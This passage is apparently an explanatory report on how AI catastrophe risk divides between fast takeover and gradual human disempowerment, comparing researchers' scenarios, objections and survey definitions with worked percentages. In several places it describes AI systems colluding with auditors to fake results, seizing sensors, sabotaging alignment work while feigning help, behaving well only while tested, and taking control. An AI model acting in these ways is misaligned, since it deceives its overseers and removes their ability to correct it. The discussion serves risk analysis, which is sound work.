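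In this model, a loop that is not yet self-sustaining could be far from the threshold or just below it. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky could accept the 2026 findings and still expect *g* to pass 1 abruptly. Someone who agrees with Christiano would expect the feedback to grow noticeably stronger each year before then, and could treat Amodei's statement as a sign of this. The findings are evidence against an explosion already being under way in September 2026, but much weaker evidence about what will happen when AI systems need less human help.

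About eight years after "Takeoff speeds", forum users disagreed even about whether a takeoff had started. One pointed out that the world economy had not doubled in four years or visibly accelerated, so there had been little chance yet to observe whether takeoff was slow by Christiano's definition. Another thought it had begun, because existing systems were better than most people at some kinds of work and were speeding up programming and mathematics, although they remained weak elsewhere. Older models assumed a clear moment when AI reached human level, but such uneven abilities make that moment hard to identify.

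Christiano had expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world that AI had already transformed. The first of these users also concluded that if superintelligence were only a year or two away, it would arrive in a world that still looked fairly ordinary, and the takeoff would be fast in Christiano's sense even though AI had been improving steadily for years. In 2026, a forecast that superintelligence will arrive soon is therefore harder to reconcile with a slow takeoff than it was in 2018, unless AI's effect on the economy grows very quickly.

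None of the researchers who had published a division of their risk appears to have revised it since the start of 2025, although anyone who became more confident in a fast takeoff during 2026 would have a reason to raise the fast share. Critch's division dates from 2024. Alexander's is recent, but he published no earlier one to compare it with. Christiano warned about superintelligence in September 2026 but gave no new percentages for the categories he had used in 2023.

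## Why do researchers disagree about which route carries more risk?

Researchers who expect a sudden takeover and those who expect a slow loss of control usually both assume that AI will eventually do most work better and more cheaply than people. They disagree about whether this would be dangerous even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. If it would be, the gradual routes carry a risk that better alignment might not remove. Otherwise, most of the danger comes from power-seeking systems, which may not need decades to act.

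### The argument that people are safe because they are needed

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people a good part of what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The more important reason, in their view, is that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought. People rarely notice that this dependence protects them, because they have never lived without it.

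In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. People spend their wages on things they want, so companies have a reason to make those things. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other jobs. AI might compete with people at nearly every kind of mental work, which would leave workers without other jobs to move to.

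Competition would push companies to adopt AI even if their managers had doubts, because close human supervision would make them slower than their rivals. Employers must also meet minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions for human workers, while AI has few equivalent costs. Automation could begin before AI is ready, because people who expect it to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers strengthens the case for automation.

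States need people to pay taxes, staff the bureaucracy and serve in the army. This gives citizens some influence even under a dictator, because soldiers can refuse orders and a desperate population can revolt. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future automated state to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or similar sources and so depends less on its citizens. Rentier states can buy the loyalty of a small elite and give less attention to everyone else. If AI produced most of the wealth, all governments might be in this position, and automated police and armies would also remove the threat of mutiny.

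Duvenaud added, in conversation with Wiblin, that if 30% or 40% of people had no job and plenty of free time, protests as effective as today's could make a country ungovernable. He said that whichever party was in power would then feel forced to restrict protests, and would no longer need to let people move around freely so they could get to work.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always depended on people to spread, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to each other. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Conversations that users shared and articles by journalists ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce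 similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, and people did most of the spreading, so the case shows that a pattern can persist in AI systems but not that it could spread widely without human interest.

The final step in the argument is that people might not be able to use one system to repair another. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would relieve poverty, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that gave up some of the economic benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that did not.

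The weakest step in this argument is the one from most people losing power to everyone losing it. Rentier states are good evidence that rulers can neglect citizens they don't need, but the rulers do very well, so the example supports a fear of extreme inequality of power better than a fear that all humans will lose control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that officials and owners could also lose control, because the systems they nominally run would become too fast and complicated for them to follow. That is plausible, but they have no historical precedent for it as close as rentier states are for the earlier steps.

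### Production chains that no longer need people

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) develops the production web story from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* to illustrate harm for which no single company or government is responsible. As a real precedent, it cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market's value within minutes. People later reversed the damage.

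The story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. It turns out to be able to do almost their whole job, and a version for engineers can soon upgrade the original. Within a few years, software and robots can do nearly any work faster and more cheaply than people. Average living standards rise, and most workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that keep human staff on principle can't match their competitors' prices, so almost all of them automate or close.

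Automated companies also prefer to trade with one another, because they can close deals faster. Eventually companies in mining, construction, power, transport and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. Until then, a company that harms people risks losing its workers or customers. After that, companies have no commercial reason to take care of either, but people still rely on them for food and water. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can't digest anything else and have to protect the trees. In the best ending to the story, people shut the companies down and go through decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

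A commenter on the production web story asked where the harm comes from. A company that faithfully served its shareholders could also automate fully, join the same trading network and be just as efficient, and its profits would go to its shareholders. Competition explains why companies would automate, but not why they would use their resources against their owners' interests.

In Critch and Russell's version, the companies' AI systems learn their goals by imitating business leaders and end up pursuing an unclear mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The story is meant to show what competition can do, but much of the harm in it comes from misalignment. Someone who expects companies to solve misalignment therefore has good reason to find the story less likely.

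Pollution could cause a disaster even if every company did exactly what its owners wanted. A company keeps all the profit from draining a river but bears only a small part of the damage, so each might continue even though all the owners would be better off if every company stopped. Governments usually regulate such problems, though often late. The weakest part of the argument is its explanation of why governments would fail to act as drinking water ran out. Critch and Russell answer that by then the companies' facilities would be too well protected, and too necessary for meeting basic needs, for anyone to stop them.

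### An accumulation of smaller shocks

Kasirzadeh separates her two kinds of risk by their causes as well as their speed. In a decisive catastrophe, one superintelligent system spreads its influence through almost every part of society, and each gain makes the next easier. In an accumulative catastrophe, the harms come from many AI systems and spread only along particular connections, such as those between banks and power companies.

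Her example is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Convincing fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order or cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

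The accumulative route doesn't require any AI system to be superintelligent or to have hidden goals. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away, or that researchers will align it easily, would give a fast takeover very little probability but could still give the accumulative route a substantial one.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing COVID-19, which began as a local outbreak and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but societies resumed most of their ordinary activity, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent. Her argument most needs support on this point, because an existential catastrophe has to be permanent.

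Jedlička objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, but people interpret what is happening to them and react. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Expectations about AI could similarly change events by causing protests, new laws or refusals to use it, long before the technology could do what people feared.

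His objection is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but the alternative he describes isn't necessarily safer. He argues that some of the most important disruptions may come not only from advanced AI itself but also from social reactions to its expected arrival. If those reactions led to war, some probability would move from gradual disempowerment to war, and none to fast takeover. He also somewhat overstates what the two accounts leave out. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider protest but expect states with advanced surveillance to prevent it.

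### Why takeover might come first

The simplest argument for giving takeover the larger share of the risk is that it could pre-empt the gradual routes. If a misaligned system becomes capable of seizing control within a few years, slower processes won't have time to finish. Someone can accept every step of the argument for gradual disempowerment and still think takeover will probably happen first.

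The possibility that a fast takeover would pre-empt the gradual routes is a reason to rank takeover as the greater risk only if an early takeover is fairly likely. Critch expects most of the danger from losing control of an early AGI system to fall before 2030, and most of the gradual handover to happen in the 2030s. He still assigns the larger share of the risk to the later route, because he thinks humanity will probably survive the earlier danger.

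The two routes can also reinforce each other. In the discussion under *Gradual Disempowerment*, one co-author explained that much of their interest in the subject came from believing that gradual disempowerment makes takeover more likely, in the same way that a race between developers does. If so, a takeover coming first would not show that the slow loss of influence was harmless.

### Whether people would notice and correct a slow decline

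In rough notes on the paper, a critic argued that people could deal with gradual disempowerment as it developed. A hidden plan to seize power might be discovered too late to stop, but a slow process would give people years to study the problem, and they could use powerful AI to help. The critic also argued that people would have an enormous incentive to act if everyone, including the rich and powerful, was about to lose everything.

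One reply is that knowing about a danger often isn't enough. AI companies keep building more capable systems, even though some of their leaders think the risk is considerable, because they expect competitors to go ahead anyway. A defender of the paper also pointed to climate change, where detailed scientific warnings have not produced a sufficient international response. Their opponent was less pessimistic about current climate projections, and asked why the world is so prosperous if coordination is so difficult.

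A better reply is that people might lose their bargaining power decades before serious harm begins, while few of them have any reason to complain. Duvenaud expects the early stages to be pleasant for most people, with cheaper goods and better services. Politicians who use AI advisers might even represent their voters more effectively at first. Serious harm would begin only once the machine economy had grown so much that land or energy became scarce.

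This reply makes the slow route much harder to dismiss, but it depends on people failing to see the link between present comfort and future weakness. Kulveit, Duvenaud and others have already described that link in public. Governments sometimes protect against distant problems, for example by setting up pension funds, so it isn't obvious that they would ignore a widely discussed one for decades. The argument that people would correct course is weakest if AI also changes what they want. Citizens who loved their AI companions, or believed that machines deserved to inherit the Earth, might see the decline clearly and not object.

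### Whether owners would keep control

The most detailed dispute is about money. The critic who wrote the rough notes agreed that people would stop earning wages but argued that some would still own the companies, land and machines. If AI systems had no right to earn money, human owners would receive all the income from their work. If the systems did earn wages, competition between cheaply copied systems might push those wages down to little more than the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. This would probably create extreme inequality, but some humans would remain very powerful.

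Duvenaud answers that ownership has failed to protect powerful groups before. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the best political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but most aristocrats had little part in the enormous new source of wealth that other people created. Kings once held nearly absolute power, and many of their successors became figureheads.

The comparison with the aristocracy is weaker than it seems. Landowners missed much of the new wealth because they owned land when factories were becoming more valuable. The critic imagines people who own the AI systems, which would be like the aristocrats owning the factories. The comparison with kings fits better, because the people who run a country for a king may eventually stop obeying him. But in both cases the power went to other people, so neither shows how it could pass to machines that do what their owners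 tell them.

Duvenaud admitted that this was one of the vaguer parts of his argument and that he couldn't rule out humans collecting a small share of the income forever. A small share of a vast economy could still be a fortune, so his case also relies on scarcity. If the machine economy grows a thousandfold and the price of land rises with it, while people's incomes grow only tenfold, people can buy far more of anything that machines make cheaply, but only a hundredth as much land as before (10 ÷ 1,000). A family living on an acre might then seem wasteful to a government that could use the same resources to run millions of digital minds.

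The argument from scarcity explains how people could become richer and still lose their homes, but only if their incomes grow more slowly than the economy. If people own most of the machines, their incomes should grow about as fast as the economy. The argument is therefore not an answer to the critic unless there is a separate reason to think that owners would lose their share.

Another critic, commenting on the paper, thought human owners would probably stay in control as long as AI systems didn't tell serious lies or tamper with measurements, societies didn't give AI strong property rights before it was well aligned, and no world war broke out. The author who replied mostly agreed that these conditions would hold, but thought severe disempowerment could happen anyway, because AI systems might gain practical control over money without any legal right to it, and many business practices cause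 harm through ruthless competition without outright lies. The author expected the condition about AI rights to fail first.

They also disagreed about how much owners need to understand. The author pointed out that people already have little idea what the companies they own shares in are doing. The critic replied that shareholders get paid anyway. That is true now, but courts and governments enforce their claims, and those institutions still depend on people. The critic also asked for a simple story in which each step is plausible and AI systems, rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, end up with power. The lack of such a story is probably the largest gap in the case for total disempowerment.

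### Whether aligned AI would protect people

If AI systems are truthful and loyal to their users, they could warn people about a loss of control and help them prevent it. In the rough notes, the critic thought prevention would be especially easy if only a few dozen people had to agree, such as the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies. These people would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke an agreement, and their advisers could explain exactly what they were about to lose.

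However, an AI aligned with its owner does not necessarily protect anyone else. A system that serves a company will help it compete, even if the competition leaves millions of people without income or influence. Each country's AI might likewise follow its government's instructions in an arms race that all the governments would prefer to end.

A co-author also replied that it isn't clear whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent. Superhuman diplomats might find a compromise that human ones would miss, but they might also find better ways to threaten each other or to commit themselves to positions they can't back down from. The less capable side might reject a complicated deal for fear of a trick. Nobody has evidence about how superhuman negotiators would behave.

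The critic also tried to build the best case for the other side. Customers might prefer AI that flatters them, so companies would stop selling systems that tell unwelcome truths. Two countries might want their AI systems to enforce a treaty, but neither system could trust the other without inspecting how it was trained, and neither country would allow an inspection that might reveal its secrets. The critic found this case more convincing than expected. But AI systems would still need to be accurate in work that people can check, and that accuracy might carry over to questions about the future. The critic still thought takeover by misaligned AI, or by humans using AI, was much more likely.

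Another argument is that gradual disempowerment requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years, which would be an unstable state. During that time, people could assign millions of AI systems to improving alignment. If these systems were reasonably trustworthy, each generation could help make the next one better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work while pretending to help, and the main danger would again be takeover.

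This argument works better against stories about mildly misaligned AI than against *Gradual Disempowerment* as a whole, since Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose influence even if each system did what its owner wanted. The critic acknowledged that alignment might stay middling because nobody can tell whether an improvement worked, or because people didn't choose to make their AI truthful.

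### Whether handing over decisions is bad

The critics also question whether people should try to keep making most decisions, since humans are often selfish, narrow-minded and badly informed. If aligned AI could govern more wisely and with better motives, refusing to let it might be a serious mistake, like insisting that a ten-year-old make a family's important decisions. People might even gain control over their lives, because AI would be better at getting them what they wanted.

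Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They don't think a culture in which AI creates most of the art and entertainment is obviously bad in itself, and they list the difference between helping people and displacing them as an open research question. They mainly worry that people would lose the ability to change course. By that standard, a patient who follows a doctor's advice hasn't lost control if they can find another doctor.

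Duvenaud thinks humans should keep control for now because they could still choose to hand it over later. If they lost it by accident, the result would be unlikely to be a future they would have chosen. This is a good argument against an accidental handover but a weaker one against a deliberate handover. Delaying a handover may also be dangerous if human leaders are likely to start a war or make some other irreversible mistake in the meantime.

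### The beliefs that decide the split

Much of the disagreement comes from different views about how hard it is to align AI. If alignment is very difficult, takeover is more likely and may also come early. If it is fairly easy, takeover is less likely and makes up a smaller share of the total risk. Suppose a researcher estimates a 20% chance of catastrophe from takeover and a 5% chance from the gradual routes, so takeover makes up 80% of the total. Good results in alignment research then persuade her to lower her estimate for takeover to 5%, while she leaves the gradual routes at 5%. Takeover's share falls to 50%, and her total estimate falls from 25% to 10%.

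Tests of whether AI models deceive their developers are some of the most relevant evidence on alignment. A test that catches a model lying shows that the problem is real, but a test that finds no deception is harder to interpret, because a more capable model might recognise the test and behave well until it was over. Such tests also provide little evidence about whether obedient AI would make societies safe, so they can't settle the part of the dispute about owners, voters and states.

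The speed of progress matters because a sudden jump leaves less time to notice and fix mistakes. A reader of the production web stories suggested that slower progress would make disasters involving many AI systems somewhat less likely, and takeover by a single system much less likely. The gradual routes would then make up a larger share of a smaller total risk. One piece of evidence on speed is the September 2026 finding that AI's contribution to its own improvement was not yet self-sustaining. But rapid progress could also speed up the gradual routes, since companies might replace most of their workers within a few years if AI suddenly became good enough.

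Evidence about how well institutions correct themselves is mixed. Critch and Russell point out that regulators learned to keep lead out of food, although the harm from any one meal was too small for anyone to notice. But the tobacco and fossil fuel industries resisted regulation for decades. All these cases come from a period when governments and companies needed people. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this need made correction possible, past successes are weak evidence that institutions will correct themselves in the future. Past failures from the same period also provide only limited support for their argument, and its central claim is difficult to test before governments and companies stop needing people.

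Better measurements could help. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, separately from labour's and capital's, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. The argument would look weaker if labour's share fell sharply in some countries while their citizens kept the same political influence, and stronger if that influence fell soon afterwards, especially in countries with strong democratic institutions. Duvenaud is helping to train a language model only on text written up to 1930. Researchers could check its predictions against what happened in the 1940s, then use the same method with a modern model to forecast how societies might change.

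Researchers who predict the same future can still disagree about whether disempowerment without a hostile AI is a catastrophe, because that is a value judgment. Suppose two researchers both expect AI to obey its owners, a small elite to control nearly everything, and most people to live comfortably but without any political influence. If only one of them thinks this destroys most of humanity's potential, she will count it as a gradual catastrophe and attribute a smaller share of catastrophe risk to fast takeover than her colleague does.

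## How much does the split depend on definitions?

Without changing her beliefs about the future, a researcher could attribute 30%, 50% or 75% of AI catastrophe risk to fast takeover, depending on how she defines "fast". Suppose she imagines 100 equally likely AI catastrophes and sorts them by how quickly AI improved, how many AI systems took part and how humans lost control.

| Growth of capability | One AI or several | Loss of control | Catastrophes |
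|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | One | Sudden seizure | 30 |
| Rapid | Several | Sudden seizure | 20 |
| Slow | Several | Sudden seizure at the end | 25 |
| Slow | Several | No seizure | 25 |

The fast share is 30% if "fast" means that a single AI takes control, 50% (30 + 20) if it means that capability grows rapidly, and 75% (30 + 20 + 25) if it means that the seizure of control is sudden. The gradual routes make up the remaining 70%, 50% and 25%, respectively.

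The strict definition of a fast takeover requires rapid growth, a single AI and a sudden seizure. It also gives 30%, but only because every single-AI catastrophe in the table is both rapid and sudden. If one AI had slowly pulled ahead of its rivals in 10 of the 25 slow catastrophes that end in a seizure, the single-AI share would rise to 40%, while the strict share would stay at 30%.

Clarke and Martin define "AI takeover" much more broadly, as any future in which AI systems with goals that are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions. If the systems in all 100 catastrophes had such goals, all 100 would count as takeovers, including the 25 in which nothing seized power.

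### How researchers have sorted the scenarios

Clarke and Martin compared seven stories about AI takeover by whether capability jumps suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what misaligned goals the systems have. They classed two of the seven as fast, the classic story of a self-improving system and Critch's flash economy. The classic story and Kokotajlo's are the two that end with a single AI in charge, so only the classic story fits both descriptions.

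Another of the seven stories, by Christiano, is slow by one test and sudden by another. Developers train AI systems to make the world look good to human judges. The AI systems running a factory might collude with the AI auditors that value its output, and report excellent quarterly results when there is no revenue. People respond by adding sensors and punishing collusion, which works for a while. Eventually the systems find it easier to control the sensors than to improve the world, and they kill or disempower anyone who could interfere. Clarke and Martin class this story as slow because capability never jumps. Someone who sorted the stories by how humans lose control might group it with the classic takeover.

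*Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, instead sorts scenarios by the technical cause of the misalignment and by the path from there to catastrophe, which is either the interaction of many systems or power-seeking by misaligned ones. It does not sort them by speed. Its companion, *Threat Model Literature Review*, puts Christiano's influence-seeking scenario on the power-seeking path, along with Ajeya Cotra's story of a single model, Alex, which a company trains on many tasks and then deploys in many copies. Clarke and Martin had classed the influence-seeking scenario as slow.

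The two classifications are compatible, since one describes how AI's abilities grow and the other why humans lose control. But DeepMind's power-seeking category includes at least one scenario that builds up over years, so it doesn't cover only fast takeover.

Even people using the same dimensions can disagree about where a scenario belongs. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written during an internship at EffiSciences, calls DeepMind's classification inadequate because some scenarios have more complicated technical causes than it allows. Clarke and Martin also warned that much of their work was interpretation of other people's scenarios and could be wrong. Survey respondents make the same judgments from much less text.

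### Slow growth with a single winner

Kokotajlo's scenario is the clearest case of a slow takeoff with a fast ending, because AI improves without a sudden jump and one system still defeats all the others. The wiki page *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* separates features that people often treat as one. The table below gives the page's entries for three of the scenarios.

| Scenario | AI changes the world significantly beforehand | Intelligence explosion | One project suddenly far ahead of everyone else combined | One project gains a decisive advantage |
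|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's fast takeoff | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kokotajlo's scenario | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | Yes | Yes, with a qualification | No | No |

If a survey defined "fast" as involving an intelligence explosion, all three would count. If the definition required a decisive advantage instead, two would count, and if it required a sudden lead, only Yudkowsky's would. According to the page, Kokotajlo's row needs splitting because he has more than one scenario in mind.

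It is hard to judge how likely this borderline case is. If AI accelerates research so much that one year brings as much progress as a century would at today's rate, a project with a one-year lead might be unbeatable. But if AI accelerates everything equally, including rivals' ability to catch up, getting one year ahead would be as hard as getting 100 years ahead is today. The truth is probably between the two. Improvements spread partly through human institutions, which are likely to speed up less than research, so faster progress should make a single winner more likely.

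It is also unclear how large a lead the winner would need. Economic reasoning suggests that a project would have to control a substantial part of the world's output or computing power before it could defeat everyone else. But Hitler controlled almost none of the world's resources in 1920 and ruled much of Europe twenty years later, so starting with few resources may not prevent a takeover.

### What counts as one AI

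*The Polarity Problem* treats the number of superintelligent systems as a separate question and suggests that futures with several are likely to be safer, because humans are less likely to lose power in them. But the number can be ambiguous. A country contains millions of people with different values and still acts as one party to a treaty. Many AI systems that agreed on a common government could likewise count as one actor or as many, and so could a million copies of the same model.

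The number of AI systems involved can also change during a catastrophe. A reader of *What failure looks like* suggested that AI systems might merge by adopting the same goals, which would spare them the coordination costs that human organisations have. In this scenario, some countries would forbid such mergers, but others would permit them for a competitive advantage, until one AI ran a whole national economy and turned on humanity. Christiano replied that merging would make the dangers he had described worse without changing the broad outline. A survey that sorted catastrophes by the number of AI systems at the end would still put this scenario in a different category from Christiano's original.

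In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed classifying threats by the group that tries to take power. He called a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately a "misaligned coalition", and his examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He pointed out that a misaligned AI on a private server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one that a company has deployed to a million people or that a major military uses throughout its operations.

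Ngo's proposal groups together cases that are usually separated into misalignment and misuse. Suppose that in 10 of the 30 catastrophes with rapid growth and a single AI, company executives helped the AI. If a survey of misalignment risk excluded those 10 as misuse, the single-AI share would fall from 30% to 22% (20 ÷ 90). Under Ngo's scheme, all 30 would count as attempts by misaligned coalitions.

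### A slow build-up with an abrupt end

In Christiano's influence-seeking scenario, years of growing dependence on AI end in a "rapid phase transition" after which humans have completely lost control. Whether the scenario counts as gradual or fast depends on whether it is classified by those years or by its last few weeks.

The boundary between Christiano's own two scenarios is also unclear. An AI system that steals a company's money may be pursuing a badly chosen measure of success, or it may never have been pursuing that measure. Christiano wrote that there was no clean line between these cases. Respondents to the 2020 survey were still asked to give each scenario a separate probability, and the survey's options overlapped in other ways too.

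Some readers have also disagreed about how violent the stories are. An article in Vox described Christiano's first scenario, about easy-to-measure goals, as one in which humans become irrelevant without necessarily dying out. A commenter on the essay objected that Christiano's phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into thinking that no robot armies seize control of the world. The commenter thought that AI systems with badly chosen goals would eventually control military forces that humanity couldn't defeat. On that reading, even the first scenario could end with a seizure of power. If 10 of the 25 catastrophes with no seizure in the table really ended that way, the sudden share would rise from 75% to 85%.

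The word "gradual" is also imprecise when it describes speed. Futurism reported that Christiano expected the end to come more gradually than Yudkowsky did. But in the podcast interview it quoted, Christiano said he imagined "something more like a year's transition" from AI systems that are already a big deal through faster and faster change. A year is gradual compared with an afternoon but very fast compared with the decades that some accounts of gradual disempowerment allow. If 15 of the 50 slow catastrophes in the table followed a takeoff of about a year, a survey that counted anything under two years as rapid would raise the share for rapid growth from 50% to 65%.

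### Which outcome a survey measures

The share also depends on which disasters the total includes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*, a post that turns his 2023 figures into diagrams, breaks down his estimates for two outcomes. He gave a 46% chance of irreversible damage to humanity's future, with AI takeover accounting for 22 percentage points, or 48% of the total. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, with takeover accounting for 11 points, or 55% of the total.

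Counting only mass death, rather than all irreversible damage, removes half of the takeover points, because Christiano thought AI systems might take control and leave most people alive. It also removes the 15 points for other lasting damage but keeps all 9 points for deaths without a takeover. Takeover's share rises because the other catastrophes lose a larger fraction of their points.

The difference between 48% and 55% is smaller than the imprecision Christiano warned about, but changing the definition could have a much larger effect for someone with different views on how AI would treat people. Christiano thought human survival after a takeover depended mainly on whether AI systems cared about humans at least a little. If they never did, and every takeover killed most people within the ten years, takeover would make up 71% of the risk of mass death (22 ÷ 31). If they always cared enough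 to spare most people, takeover would make up none of that risk, even though its probability would still be 22%.

The boundary of the broader outcome is also uncertain. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano roughly accepted the usual definition of existential risk but said he did not necessarily have a bright line. This uncertainty matters most for the 15 points of other lasting damage. If only 5 of them were drastic and permanent enough to count, the total would fall to 36% and takeover's share would rise to 61% (22 ÷ 36).

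Counting only extinction tends to raise fast takeover's share, because some gradual routes are less deadly. Clarke and Martin guessed that AI systems had perhaps an even chance of leaving some humans alone in Christiano's scenario about easy-to-measure goals, but they thought extinction was the only likely outcome in Critch's production web. Suppose everyone dies in all 75 of the catastrophes in the table that end in a sudden seizure of power, but in only 10 of the 25 that don't. Sudden seizures then account for 88% of extinctions (75 ÷ 85), compared with 75% of all catastrophes.

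### When a survey stops counting

Critch's estimates show how much a cut-off date can matter. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he places 28 of his 35 percentage points for loss of control before 2030, and 40 of his 50 points for gradual handover between 2030 and 2040 (80% in each case). The post's current text gives the 40% figure, which this report uses. Critch quoted an earlier wording that gave 44% in a reply to a reader, but that doesn't fit his own percentages.

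These are the dates at which extinction becomes unavoidable, which Critch distinguishes from the dates at which the last people die. He puts the last deaths before 2040 for the 28 points and between 2040 and 2050 for the 40 points. He doesn't date the remaining 7 points of loss of control or 10 points of gradual handover, so the shares below are ranges.

| Extinctions counted | Loss of control | Gradual handover | Share for loss of control |
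|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable before 2030 | 28 | 0–10 | 74–100% |
| Unavoidable before 2040 | 28–35 | 40–50 | 36–47% |
| Complete before 2040 | 28–35 | 0–10 | 74–100% |
| All | 35 | 50 | 41% |

With a cut-off of 2030, Critch appears to worry mostly about a sudden loss of control, although his total leans toward the gradual route. The second and third rows both use a cut-off of 2040 but differ in what must have happened by then. He would give the gradual route more than half of the risk that extinction will have become unavoidable by 2040, but about a quarter at most of the risk that humanity will already be extinct.

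Some gradual catastrophes, such as Christiano's scenario about easy-to-measure goals, have no identifiable date, so they can't be placed before or after a cut-off. A respondent who expected that scenario might reasonably answer "no" when asked whether humanity will have lost control by 2040.

Christiano's ten-year limit starts when powerful AI arrives, not on a calendar date. If that AI arrived in 2045, the ten years would run until 2055, and a survey with a deadline of 2050 would cover only the first five. Such a limit also excludes any loss of influence that takes several decades to complete after powerful AI arrives, however early it begins.

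### What a survey would need to ask

A survey could avoid most of these problems by asking about each feature separately:

- How long does AI take to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it?
- Does one AI system end up in control, or several, and do copies of one model count as one?
- Do humans lose control within days or weeks, or over years?
- Would the loss of control have happened if people had not already come to depend on AI?
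- Are the AI systems acting against the people who own them, or helping some of those people take power?
- Do most people die, and if not, what does humanity permanently lose?
- When does the outcome become unavoidable, and when does the harm happen?

Separate answers about each feature are not enough to calculate a fast share, because they don't show how often the features occur together. The researcher with 100 catastrophes would report that 50% involve rapid growth, 30% a single AI and 75% a sudden seizure of control. In her case, 30% have all three. Another researcher could give the same three answers and think that no catastrophe has all three. In 30 of his 100 catastrophes, a single AI might slowly pull ahead and then suddenly seize control. The other 70 would involve several AIs: 45 with rapid growth and a sudden seizure, 5 with rapid growth and no seizure, and 20 with slow growth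 and no seizure.

Asking for a probability for every combination would solve this, but three yes-or-no features already produce eight combinations, and few respondents would have considered them all. It would be easier to make each question depend on the last. A survey could ask how likely a sudden seizure is if an AI catastrophe happens, how likely it is that a single AI carries out that seizure, and how likely it is that capability had grown rapidly in such a case. Both researchers would answer 75% and 40% to the first two questions, but the first would answer 100% to the third and the second would answer 0%. Multiplying each researcher's answers gives a fast takeover a share of 30% for the first and zero for the second.

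## How much does the total risk estimate depend on the split?

Someone who becomes more confident that takeoff will be fast will usually raise her estimate of the total risk. How much she raises it depends on how much more dangerous she thinks a fast takeoff is than a slow one. The effect of preventing one route entirely needs a separate calculation. Her total may fall by much less than the probability she gave that route, because humanity could avoid a sudden takeover and still lose control gradually.

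### How the total changes with the chance of a fast takeoff

Let *q* be the probability of a fast takeoff, and let *r*(fast) and *r*(slow) be the probabilities of an AI catastrophe after a fast and a slow takeoff. If every future contains one or the other, the total risk *T* is:

*T* = *q* × *r*(fast) + (1 − *q*) × *r*(slow)

Suppose a researcher thinks a fast takeoff is 20% likely. She thinks a catastrophe would follow a fast takeoff 60% of the time and a slow one 10% of the time. Her total risk estimate is 12% + 8% = 20%. Fast takeoff accounts for 12 of those 20 percentage points, or 60% of the risk, although she thinks it is only 20% likely. The table shows what happens if she changes only *q*.

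| Chance of a fast takeoff | Total risk | Part of the total that follows a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 35% | 86% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% |

Each ten-point increase in *q* adds five points to her total, because the two risks are 50 points apart. For someone who thinks both kinds of takeoff carry a 15% risk, the total is 15% whatever the value of *q*. Someone who expects a sudden jump to frighten governments into acting might put *r*(fast) below *r*(slow), in which case a higher *q* would lower the total.

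In this example, *r*(fast) covers every catastrophe that follows a fast takeoff, whether or not a single system seizes control, so the 60% is not the share for fast takeover alone.

### Why the share does not determine the total

Two people with the same share can have very different totals, so a reader also needs the absolute probability of at least one part to calculate the total. The researcher gives catastrophes after a fast takeoff a probability of 12% and a 60% share of the risk, so the total is 12% ÷ 60% = 20%.

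A change in the share doesn't show whether the total went up or down. Suppose the researcher later reports that fast takeoff accounts for 75% of the risk. She may have found reassuring evidence about slow takeoffs and cut *r*(slow) to 5%, which lowers her total to 16%. Or she may have decided that a fast takeoff is more likely than she thought and raised *q* to one in three, which raises her total to about 27%.

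### Rohin Shah's reliance on gradual progress

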